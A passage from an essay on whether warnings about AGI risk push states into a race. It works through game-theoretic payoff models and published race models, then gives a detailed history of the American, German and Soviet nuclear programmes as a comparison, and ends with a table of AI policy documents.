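Now suppose the rival is racing. A state that holds back loses L if there is no disaster and C if there is, so on average it gets −(1 − q)L − qC. If it races too, it has an equal chance of gaining V and losing L whenever there is no disaster. When V equals L these cancel out and leave −pC. Racing is better if −pC is greater than −(1 − q)L − qC, which rearranges to:

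(1 − q)L > (p − q)C

The left side is the defeat that a state risks by staying out, and the right side is the extra danger it creates by joining in. With C set at 100, four cases show how the choice can change:

| V and L | p | q | Each, if both hold back | Lone racer | State holding back alone | Each, if both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | Race |
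| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −19 | −20 | Hold back |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 17 | −37 | −20 | Race |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Do what the rival does |

If there is no danger of disaster, racing dominates, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Adding a 20% chance of disaster if both states race, and 10% if only one does, makes holding back dominate, because the left side of both conditions is then 9 and the right side is 10. Raising the stakes to 30 increases the left side to 27, so racing dominates again. Both states then race and lose 20 each, though both would have got 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

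In the last case a lone racer causes most of the danger. The left side is 8.5, which is less than the 15 a state would risk by racing alone but more than the 5 it would add by joining a rival. Each state therefore does what it expects the other to do. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

A danger claim alone could move two states from the first case to the second and stop a race. A power claim could then move them to the third case and restart it. Most warnings make both claims, so their effect depends on how much of each the listener believes. For example, two states in the second case would start racing if they heard that the stakes were three times as high as they had thought and the danger 1.5 times as great. Two states in the third case would stop racing if they heard that the stakes were a third higher and the danger three times as great.

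A state whose rival is already racing may have little reason to hold back alone. If one state racing creates a 50% chance of disaster and a second raises it to 52%, stakes of only 10 are enough to make the second state join.

### Where the numbers come from

Realists could accept all of this and say that the real stakes are high enough to make racing the best choice whatever other states do. But nobody has measured those stakes. The RAND strategy that Clark described lists five main uncertainties for American planners, including how near the danger is, whether rivals could agree to restraint, and whether any country could get a decisive lead. A planner would need to settle such questions before putting numbers into the example.

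Experts disagree widely about the answers, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains several competing views. One contributor, James Fearon, doubts that AGI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons, and the attacker could never test the whole plan in advance. A government that believed Fearon would put a much lower value on L than one that believed Aschenbrenner. Even if the two governments were equally rational and equally distrustful of their rivals, only one of them would race.

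Another contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability whether or not those beliefs are correct. This is a serious problem for the claim that states would race whatever was said, because even if distrust is permanent, warnings can change how bad leaders think defeat would be.

### What the published models assume

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. In their model, one country or the other is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B, but if either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x of being first, where x is less than 0.5. Accelerating therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does.

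Each country's incentive to accelerate is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in its chance of being first multiplied by how much more being first is worth than being second. If this is greater than the cost, c, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, each does what it expects the other to do. Suppose being first is worth 60 more than being second, and accelerating raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points. The incentive is then 12, so the countries would race if the cost were 10 but could both hold back if it were 15.

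Holding back is never a dominant strategy in this model, because a single accelerating country creates all the risk. A second country adds none by joining in, as if p and q were equal in the two-state example. So no warning about the danger, however frightening, could persuade a country to hold back if it expected its rival to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations and say that strategies would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. The result depends on that assumption, which is doubtful for AI. A second project under pressure could have its own accident, and its presence could make the first project more careless.

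In another version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and collect ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. The closer AGI is, the more its rewards and dangers count compared with those returns. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, they count a ninth as much as the returns, and at 50% they count equally. A forecast that AGI is near therefore makes countries keener to race if the reward for accelerating exceeds the danger, and keener to hold back if the danger is greater. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

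Katzke and Futerman start from realism but are more hopeful. They assume that states mainly want to survive and have little wish to dominate, a view known as defensive realism. In the two-state example, this is like setting V at 0 and L at 30. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.1, a state that races alone loses 10 on average, so it holds back if its rival does. If the rival races, the state loses 37 by holding back and 32 by racing, so it races too. Fear of losing can therefore make both states race even when neither wants to win.

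They represent this trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. The lone racer's payoff is low because its project might provoke a war, escape its control, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. The project could avoid provoking an attack only if rivals did not understand superintelligence, did not know about the project, or expected to win themselves. If rivals did not understand superintelligence, there would be no race to win. They would probably notice a project that needed so much electricity and equipment. If they expected to win, the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

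Nathan Sears thought that threats to all humanity exposed a flaw in realism, because no state can survive human extinction and yet states fail to remove such threats. Katzke and Futerman reply with an example in which the United States believes that it has a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. A state that cares only about survival will then build, but it would hold back if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10%.

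The disagreement is then about whether inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman think so, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian uses of AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, are less optimistic about arms control for AI. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets.

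Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also arrive at a trust dilemma, but they build up to it from the race argument. They first grant that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or probably will. These assumptions produce a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

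They then add the dangers of racing, which lower each state's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. Racing still dominates, so the added danger alone gives neither state a reason to stop. Next they reduce the lone racer's payoff to 3, because the leader might not get a decisive advantage. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and it might need to be many steps ahead to gain that advantage. Racing and holding back are now equally good against a restrained rival. Holding back becomes the better choice against such a rival only in the last step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation and deterrence.

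Anyone who thinks cooperation would achieve little can therefore accept most of the argument and still see no reason to hold back. The argument would be stronger if it also subtracted some of the danger from the lone racer's payoff, since that state could lose control of its AI even without a competitor.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that racing could persuade a rival to start. The limited evidence on China's aims gives them some support. A realist would reply that a government can't count on a rival holding back when a mistake might mean losing its own independence.

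### How recklessly states race

Warnings could also affect how much care states take once they are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that several teams are already competing and models how much safety they would give up. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The lower the winner's level of safety, the more likely a disaster.

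The model also includes the teams' enmity towards one another. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. If capability varies as much as safety does, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the formulas give two teams with enmity of 1 a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, their chance of disaster falls to zero.

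Framing AI in national terms is dangerous even if every state would have raced anyway, because a speech that makes a rival's success seem more terrible gives the states already racing a reason to be less careful.

Information also makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. This fits Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead leaves room for safety. It also means that news of a rival close behind could lead to more corner-cutting than vague talk about AI's power would.

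Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks more openness could make states safer. She worries about a long period before AGI in which states misjudge one another's abilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might shorten it. Her view and that of Armstrong and colleagues could both be right, because she is mainly concerned with war and they are concerned with accidents. Knowing exactly how far ahead a rival is might keep a government from attacking by mistake, but might also tempt it to skip a safety test.

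*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and brought larger immediate rewards, but it increased the risk to the person who chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came partly from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and that attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. Governments have advisers and more time to think, but the result suggests that competition can make people reckless even if nobody tells them that a rival has evil intentions.

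### When defeat seems as bad as disaster

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which the three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might similarly "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival.

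This is a prediction about officials, but the two-state example shows how such reasoning could work. If defeat is as bad as disaster, L and C are both 100. Against a racing rival, a state would then race whenever p is less than 1, even at a 99% risk of disaster, because it would consider holding back and losing just as bad. To restrain such a state, a warning would have to convince it that living under a rival's dominance is better than extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view of the atomic bomb, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

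Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose preventing the race through deterrence. Under their plan, "mutually assured AI malfunction", states would threaten to sabotage or hack any project to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, to bomb it. In the example, these threats lower what a lone racer can expect to gain. If the threats were credible, states could hold back without trusting one another, so even a thorough realist need not think a race is inevitable.

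Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the plan would remain stable. A government might fire missiles at a data centre because of a mistaken report about what was inside. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually let developers do without the large data centres that are easy to threaten. And the plan works only if leaders already believe warnings that superintelligence would be decisive or extremely dangerous, since otherwise they would not expect anyone to attack over it.

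Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that races risks being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of AI. The first two risks should worry even a government that cares only about its own country. The United States could provoke a contest with China and then lose it. War could break out because AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A weaker nuclear power that fears falling behind could also be tempted to automate its launch decisions. Loss of control threatens everyone, and whether it happens may depend on the least cautious competitor. These are good reasons not to race, but they do not show that governments will act on them.

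Rendall and colleagues also recommend that states share methods for keeping AI under control. This needs little trust, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Sharing safety research would help states that were going to race anyway. In the third case of the two-state example, halving the chances of disaster would halve what each state loses. In the second case, where danger was holding both states back, the same improvement would make them start racing and create a 10% risk of disaster where there had been none. Sharing the research therefore looks much better to someone who thinks the race is inevitable than to someone who thinks fear could still prevent it.

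Rendall and colleagues think that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it, but more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control. Persuading them to take superintelligence seriously could make them more careful with their own AI, but also more willing to attack a rival's.

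## Whether scientists' warnings started the nuclear arms race

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of states racing for a technology that they thought could decide a war. Roosevelt did very little in response to Albert Einstein's 1939 warning that Germany might build a bomb, and a much less famous technical estimate did more to change American policy. In the more familiar account, Einstein's warning led Roosevelt to start the Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union had to follow, which would give critics of AI warnings a clear example of worried scientists starting an arms race.

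### Szilard's appeals in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, learned in January 1939 that two chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. If splitting an atom released neutrons, those neutrons could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might release enough energy to power or destroy a city. In his posthumous memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Szilard recalls that he immediately wanted to test whether the neutrons existed and to have laboratories in America, Britain and France keep the answer secret from Germany.

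Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, did not see the need at first and answered "Nuts". When Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, he said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented some radium and detected the neutrons on 3 March. He and Fermi agreed, without any government's help, to delay their papers, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris published the same finding and would not cooperate. His refusal ended the attempt at restraint, and Columbia's head of physics then decided to publish everything.

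Szilard then appealed for support. Columbia had already arranged for Fermi to meet Navy officials in March, but the officials only asked him to keep them informed, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. In July Szilard began to worry that Belgium might sell Germany uranium from the Congo. He asked Einstein to help warn the Belgians, which led to the letter to Roosevelt.

In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein and Szilard (1939) began with the hope that uranium would become "a new and important source of energy". They thought a bomb was conceivable but "much less certain" (extract in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). They wrote that if it worked, one bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. They added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

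The scientists claimed that nuclear weapons would be powerful and began to make a case for racing to build them. Unlike most people who warn about AI, they did not describe a danger to everyone, and they wanted the government to support the research.

Roosevelt did not hear about the warning until 11 October, when his friend Alexander Sachs, an economist, visited him. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 1999), says that Roosevelt worried about finding the money but agreed the next morning, because he could not risk Hitler being the only one with such bombs. He appointed a committee, which promised $6,000 for materials. Szilard called the promise "a comedy of errors", since he had only wanted official recognition to help him raise private money. By his account, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction between June 1939 and April 1940.

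In February 1940 Szilard tried to pressure the government instead, by sending a journal a paper on how to produce a chain reaction. Einstein wrote that the paper would be published in due course if the government was not interested. This got them another meeting, where officials asked Szilard to hold the paper back. Later that year he and other scientists joined a technical subcommittee, but the chairman opened its meeting by announcing that he would dissolve it afterwards. The chairman feared a congressional investigation if the government wasted half a million dollars on the advice of people who were not long-standing American citizens. Work stopped for another six months, until Columbia received a contract for $40,000.

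Roosevelt learned something new from Einstein's letter and created a committee in response, but the letter did not start a crash programme. Even after the world's most famous scientist had warned him that Hitler might get a terrible weapon, his government worried more about wasting money.

### The estimate that persuaded Washington

In 1939 nobody knew whether a bomb would work or be ready in time for the war. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Scientists soon learned that the useful part of uranium was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Separating it looked almost hopeless. With one method, a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to produce a gram.

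Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235 and would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). This made a bomb look much easier to build. Their estimate of the weight was far too low, but even the later, higher estimates allowed for a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

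The Frisch-Peierls memorandum also gave a nearly complete argument for racing Germany to build the bomb. It said the bomb would be "practically irresistible" as a weapon, but would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. Germany could already be building one, however, because all the theory had been published, and no shelter would protect people from it. It concluded that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb, so Britain should start production at once, even if it never intended to attack.

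Frisch and Peierls described terrible harm to the bomb's targets, not to its builders. In the two-state example, they raised L, the loss if a rival wins, and left out C, the harm from a disaster that hurts everyone. A government that believed them had strong reason to hurry. They also admitted that they had no evidence of a German project and that perhaps no one in Germany had had the idea yet.

The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to study whether a uranium bomb could be built. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a factory costing about £5 million could make three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. It added that the effort would be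 worthwhile even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without such a weapon.

In the spring of 1941 Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of the US government's wartime science, asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee*, written on behalf of the reviewers, warned in May that America must not let an enemy be the first to use fission, the splitting of atoms, for military purposes. But the reviewers could not promise a bomb before 1945. They expected radioactive material to drop on an enemy, and an engine for ships, sooner than that. Bush found their report disappointing, and a second one in July was no better.

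A few days later he received a draft of the MAUD report, and he and his deputy, James Conant, went to work at once. The two reports are useful to compare because he read both within about two months. The American reviewers had argued that there was a race but offered no clear prospect of a bomb, while the MAUD report included a design, a cost estimate and a date. The reputation of the British scientists also helped, but mostly the detail made the threat worth acting on.

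Conant had wanted to shelve uranium research for the rest of the war, but he changed his mind in September 1941: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first" (Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014). On 9 October Bush briefed Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible on research but to come back before starting production. The National Academy of Sciences' third report (1941), dated 6 November, said that such bombs might dominate military action within a few years. It estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million.

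Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a month later, so it is hard to say how much effect the estimate would have had on its own. Roosevelt ordered faster research while the United States was still at peace, but the decisions to plan for production came after it entered the war. According to Gosling, the scientists had plenty of money by the spring of 1942 but not enough time.

### A race with a rival that was barely running

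The scientists were right that Germany had started a nuclear project. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the German army had physicists working under Kurt Diebner by September 1939, before Roosevelt saw Einstein's letter. The letter therefore did not provoke the German project.

But they were wrong about how far Germany would get. Gosling concludes that Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start, because its government never settled on a coherent strategy. Considine (2022), in *Narrative and nuclear weapons politics*, calls the race "a mostly imagined one". She accepts that American scientists and officials sincerely believed the race was real, although they knew by 1944 that the German threat was unfounded.

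Germany's case is also evidence against the idea that a government will race to build a decisive weapon once it knows one may be possible. Germany was at war, its own chemists had discovered fission, and its army was studying fission's military uses. Yet it never made a serious effort to build the bomb.

Fear of Hitler helped start the American bomb programme, but the Americans continued it after that danger had passed, as critics of a race for AI often point out. By then, officials had other reasons for wanting the bomb. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, dated 23 April 1945, Groves (1945), who ran the project, wrote that the bomb's purpose was to win the war more quickly. He added that America's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons.

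### What Stalin learned from spies and from Hiroshima

Soviet physicists wrote to their leaders too. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the country's defence chief to pursue atomic energy for military purposes. Two physicists at Maslov's institute in Kharkiv, unaware of similar work in the West, described how to build a bomb in a proposal held by the University of Maryland. No programme followed, and Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in June.

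Georgii Flerov was more persistent. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. Bush had blocked publication in 1940 for security reasons, and Szilard had wanted such secrecy to keep Germany from building a bomb. In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own nuclear programme.

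Flerov's letter resembles Einstein's, but it may have mattered even less. Peierls, whose memorandum had led to the MAUD Committee, reviewed the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books in 1995. He thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference, because Stalin had better information. A spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Soviet intelligence also obtained the MAUD report, almost certainly from the British official John Cairncross, and news of the German project.

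So the report that persuaded Bush also helped persuade Stalin. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg likewise attribute the Kremlin's interest to secret reports of British and American work. Until then, Soviet officials had assumed that no one could make such a weapon in the foreseeable future. They could easily dismiss a Soviet scientist's warning as speculation, but had much more difficulty dismissing news that two other governments were spending money on the idea.

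Even so, Stalin did not race to build a bomb at first. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* recounts that in September 1942 he allowed research into whether a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the documents. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had very little uranium and few working machines.

Stalin changed his mind after the Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later he set up a special committee and told Kurchatov that he could have anything he asked for. In January 1946, according to the Wilson Center, Stalin told him to do the work "quickly in the crude basic manner", using what the spies had found. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had already supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union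 tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and that the Americans would use it. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. Stalin did not expect another war soon, but he feared that the Americans would use their monopoly on the bomb to dictate the terms of the peace.

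For almost three years before Hiroshima, Stalin had accurate reports of the bomb's power but treated it as a research project. This suggests that claims about a weapon's power are much less persuasive than a demonstration. But in 1942 the German army was advancing deep into Soviet territory, so he may have believed the reports fully and lacked the resources for a larger program.

### Four attempts at restraint

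Some of the scientists who helped build the bomb later tried to prevent an arms race. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was among the first. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, and to offer to put atomic energy under international control. Churchill was hostile when they met in May. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but in September the two leaders rejected the idea together and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians, although Stalin already knew about the bomb project.

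In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, argued that America could not keep its discoveries secret forever. They predicted a nuclear arms race, advised against using the bomb to make Japan surrender, and suggested demonstrating it in an uninhabited place first. A panel of senior physicists, including Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using the bomb. The petition never reached him.

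The Franck group's prediction was accurate, but they were asking officials to give up a possible quick victory to reduce a danger that was years away. They also wrote when the bomb was almost ready. Szilard had needed only one sympathetic president to start research, but by 1945 anyone who wanted to hold the bomb back had to overcome a large organization and its plans.

After the war, governments briefly took much bolder ideas seriously. In 1946 an American group under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal proposed that an international body should control the raw materials and do all the dangerous atomic work itself. In June Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The accounts reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics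 and states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. The Soviet Union also thought that the Americans wanted to make their advantage permanent.

Baruch made agreement harder by insisting that no country could veto the control body's decisions. Peierls thought Stalin would have refused even without this condition. By June 1946 Stalin's crash programme was ten months old, and the Americans were proposing to keep their bombs until the controls were in place. Stalin would have had to give up a bomb he expected to have soon in return for a promise from the only country that already had one.

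The last of these attempts most resembles today's warnings about AI, because experts were advising their own government not to build something that nobody yet had. After the Soviet test of 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others called for a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed building it. Most of them thought it could become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Rabi, who had disagreed about a ten per cent risk in 1939, now proposed inviting other countries to renounce the bomb too.

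Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, says the bomb's supporters won by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. This was easy to believe because the Soviet atomic test had come much earlier than the Americans expected, but they had no information about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb.

At first, neither the Americans nor the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb design that would work. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that the Americans had been wrong on every important point until 1950, and they found the right approach only in the spring of 1951. Soviet scientists worked until 1954 on an early American design they had learned about from spies, but never made it work. The bomb they tested in 1953 was Andrei Sakharov's own design.

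Following the committee's advice might have slowed the race, because Truman's decision made the Soviet effort more urgent, but it probably could not have prevented the race. Kurchatov had begun work on a hydrogen bomb right after the 1949 test, and by 1950 his scientists had as many useful ideas as the Americans. Fermi and Rabi's proposal depended on Stalin agreeing to stop, and nothing in his response to the Baruch Plan suggests he would have.

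These failures give some support to both sides of the argument about AI. There is no sign that Bohr, Franck or the General Advisory Committee made any leader keener to race, which is the effect critics of AI warnings might expect. The leaders they addressed already knew how powerful the bomb was, so they learned nothing new about its advantages from a warning about its danger. But warnings of a danger to everyone did not restrain those leaders either, even when they came from the people who knew most about the weapon. Each time, the leaders were more afraid of losing an advantage or falling behind a rival.

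### Would the bomb have come anyway?

Somebody would almost certainly have thought of the bomb without Szilard, Frisch or Peierls. The MAUD Committee believed that its approach would occur to "any capable physicist". Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that two Soviet physicists had independently worked out that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, after reading a paper Peierls had published. The MAUD Committee had the same figure. Japan also attempted atomic research during the war, though shortages kept it from becoming a high priority.

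It is less certain when a bomb would have been ready without Einstein's letter, but the letter probably brought it forward by a few months at most. The letter produced only a committee and a few thousand dollars in funding. Bush persuaded Roosevelt to set up a national science organization in June 1940 because France was falling, not because of uranium. By early 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, was campaigning for faster uranium work, and the British estimate would have arrived that summer in any case.

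The Frisch–Peierls memorandum mattered more because the Americans finished the bomb only just in time to use it in the war. Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to hurry in October 1941. The first test came 45 months later, in July 1945, and Japan surrendered within a month. If the British estimate had come six months later and delayed everything else by as much, the first bomb would have been ready in early 1946, when the war would probably have been over.

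Truman would then have had an expensive, unfinished project in peacetime. He might have continued it slowly, or Congress might have cut it. Stalin would still have had his spies' reports, but without the bombing of Hiroshima he might not have started a crash programme until much later. The first tests might have come around 1950 or after.

The delay could also have been shorter. By May 1941 American scientists had shown that plutonium, a newly discovered element, split more readily than uranium-235, which gave them another route to a bomb. They might have made their own convincing estimate within a year or so. Nobody can test such guesses, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, warns that there are no direct counterfactuals in history.

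The scientists' advocacy therefore probably affected when the bomb arrived, but not whether it did. By making the bomb available in 1945, the scientists made Hiroshima possible, and Hiroshima turned Soviet research into a race. This is the best evidence in the nuclear record for the critics' view, but it concerns people who called for a weapon because they feared a rival, rather than people who feared the weapon itself and urged restraint.

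### How far the comparison carries to AI

Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that people have compared AI to at least fifty things, but that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. American officials use it to call for a Manhattan Project for AI, and their opponents use it to call for an international inspectorate.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She thinks the comparison is useful even though the technologies differ, because it provides ideas about deterrence, examples of what fails, and precedents for radical proposals. None of these uses requires history to repeat itself. The two situations would have to be much more alike to predict that warnings about AI will cause a race because warnings about the bomb did, and that prediction relies on a single case.

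A big difference between the atomic bomb and AI is who builds the technology. In 1941 no private company would have spent tens of millions of dollars on an untested bomb, so the scientists had to persuade a government. AI companies raise their own money and find their own customers, so they would still have released their models this year if everybody who worries about AI had kept quiet.

Private control also changes who has to heed a warning. Gibbons compares the head of a leading AI company to an American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Releasing a powerful model does not kill anyone directly, but it can give millions of people access to the model, and some of them may use it to do harm. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Bohr needed to convince only two or three leaders, but someone warning about AI may need to convince several governments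 and all the leading companies.

AI is also useful for far more than war. A state could give up the bomb without harming its factories or hospitals, but giving up advanced AI could mean losing large economic benefits. This supports the realists' view that governments would want AI even if no one had warned about its power. AI's civilian uses are also why most of the scholars Hatz reviews don't describe competition over AI as a whole as an arms race, though many see a risk of one in its military uses.

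The bomb also had a clear test of success. It exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and after Hiroshima nobody could doubt that it worked. AI has no such test, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI. Progress comes through a series of models that people in Washington and Beijing can often try for themselves, so Chinese officials can learn what the latest public model can do without relying on spies or on essays warning of extinction.

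Gradual progress in AI may make a sudden race like Stalin's less likely, because no single event will reveal the technology's power. But it may also make agreement harder. After Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of atomic energy, and Hatz finds no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. Without a clear finish, a government also can't be sure it has won, so the fear of falling behind could continue as long as the technology improves.

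Two lessons from the 1940s seem to depend less on these differences. One is that governments can badly misjudge rivals who work in secret. The Americans overestimated the German project, expected the Soviet atomic bomb to take much longer than it did, and then worried too much that the Soviet Union was ahead on the hydrogen bomb. An official who hears today that China is about to overtake America, or that it has no interest in superintelligence, has good reason to ask what the evidence is.

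Secrets also leak. Ord concludes that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would have rivals close behind and little time to work on safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a long American lead to make superintelligence safe. The United States had the bomb to itself for four years despite Fuchs's spying, because Stalin needed that time to find uranium and build reactors. A country that stole a finished model's weights could skip most of the equivalent work, though it would still need enough chips to run the model.

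## What policy documents give as the reason to race

Most policy documents on AI argue that the country that leads in AI will have the stronger economy or armed forces. Writers who urge speed say little about losing control of AI, and two politicians and advisers who did discuss it used it as another reason to beat China. Historians of the atomic bomb can read the private notes of the officials who decided to build it, but the record on AI is still mostly public documents, which officials write to persuade. These documents still show which arguments officials expected to work, and whether they repeated the warnings about danger along with the claims about power.

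The table compares six texts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed the two from 2019, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the three from 2025.

| Text | Why AI matters | What stands in the way | What the writers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order on AI leadership, February 2019 | National security and American leadership | Losing the American advantage | A plan to protect that advantage |
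| National commission on AI, interim report, November 2019 | A strategic asset in a contest between powers | China | Military and defence measures |
| US-China Commission, November 2024 | The leader will shift the balance of power and profit for decades | China | A programme to reach AGI first |
| Trump's order on AI, January 2025 | "American technological leadership" | Existing safeguards | Fewer safeguards |
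| Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025 | A "transformative industry" | Too much regulation, and authoritarian states that misuse AI | Lighter regulation |
| European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Europe as a "global leader" | Weak competitiveness | A more competitive Europe |

Only the US-China Commission asked for AGI. A government could have any of the other reasons even if it expected AI only to improve factories, software and aircraft.

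### Counting words in the earlier texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tagged passages in their 25 texts with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They took the initial codes from securitization theory, added more after a first reading, and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They wanted to distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. A writer who treats it as a threat names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional measures, while one who treats it as a risk describes harms that could come from many directions and asks for lasting precautions.

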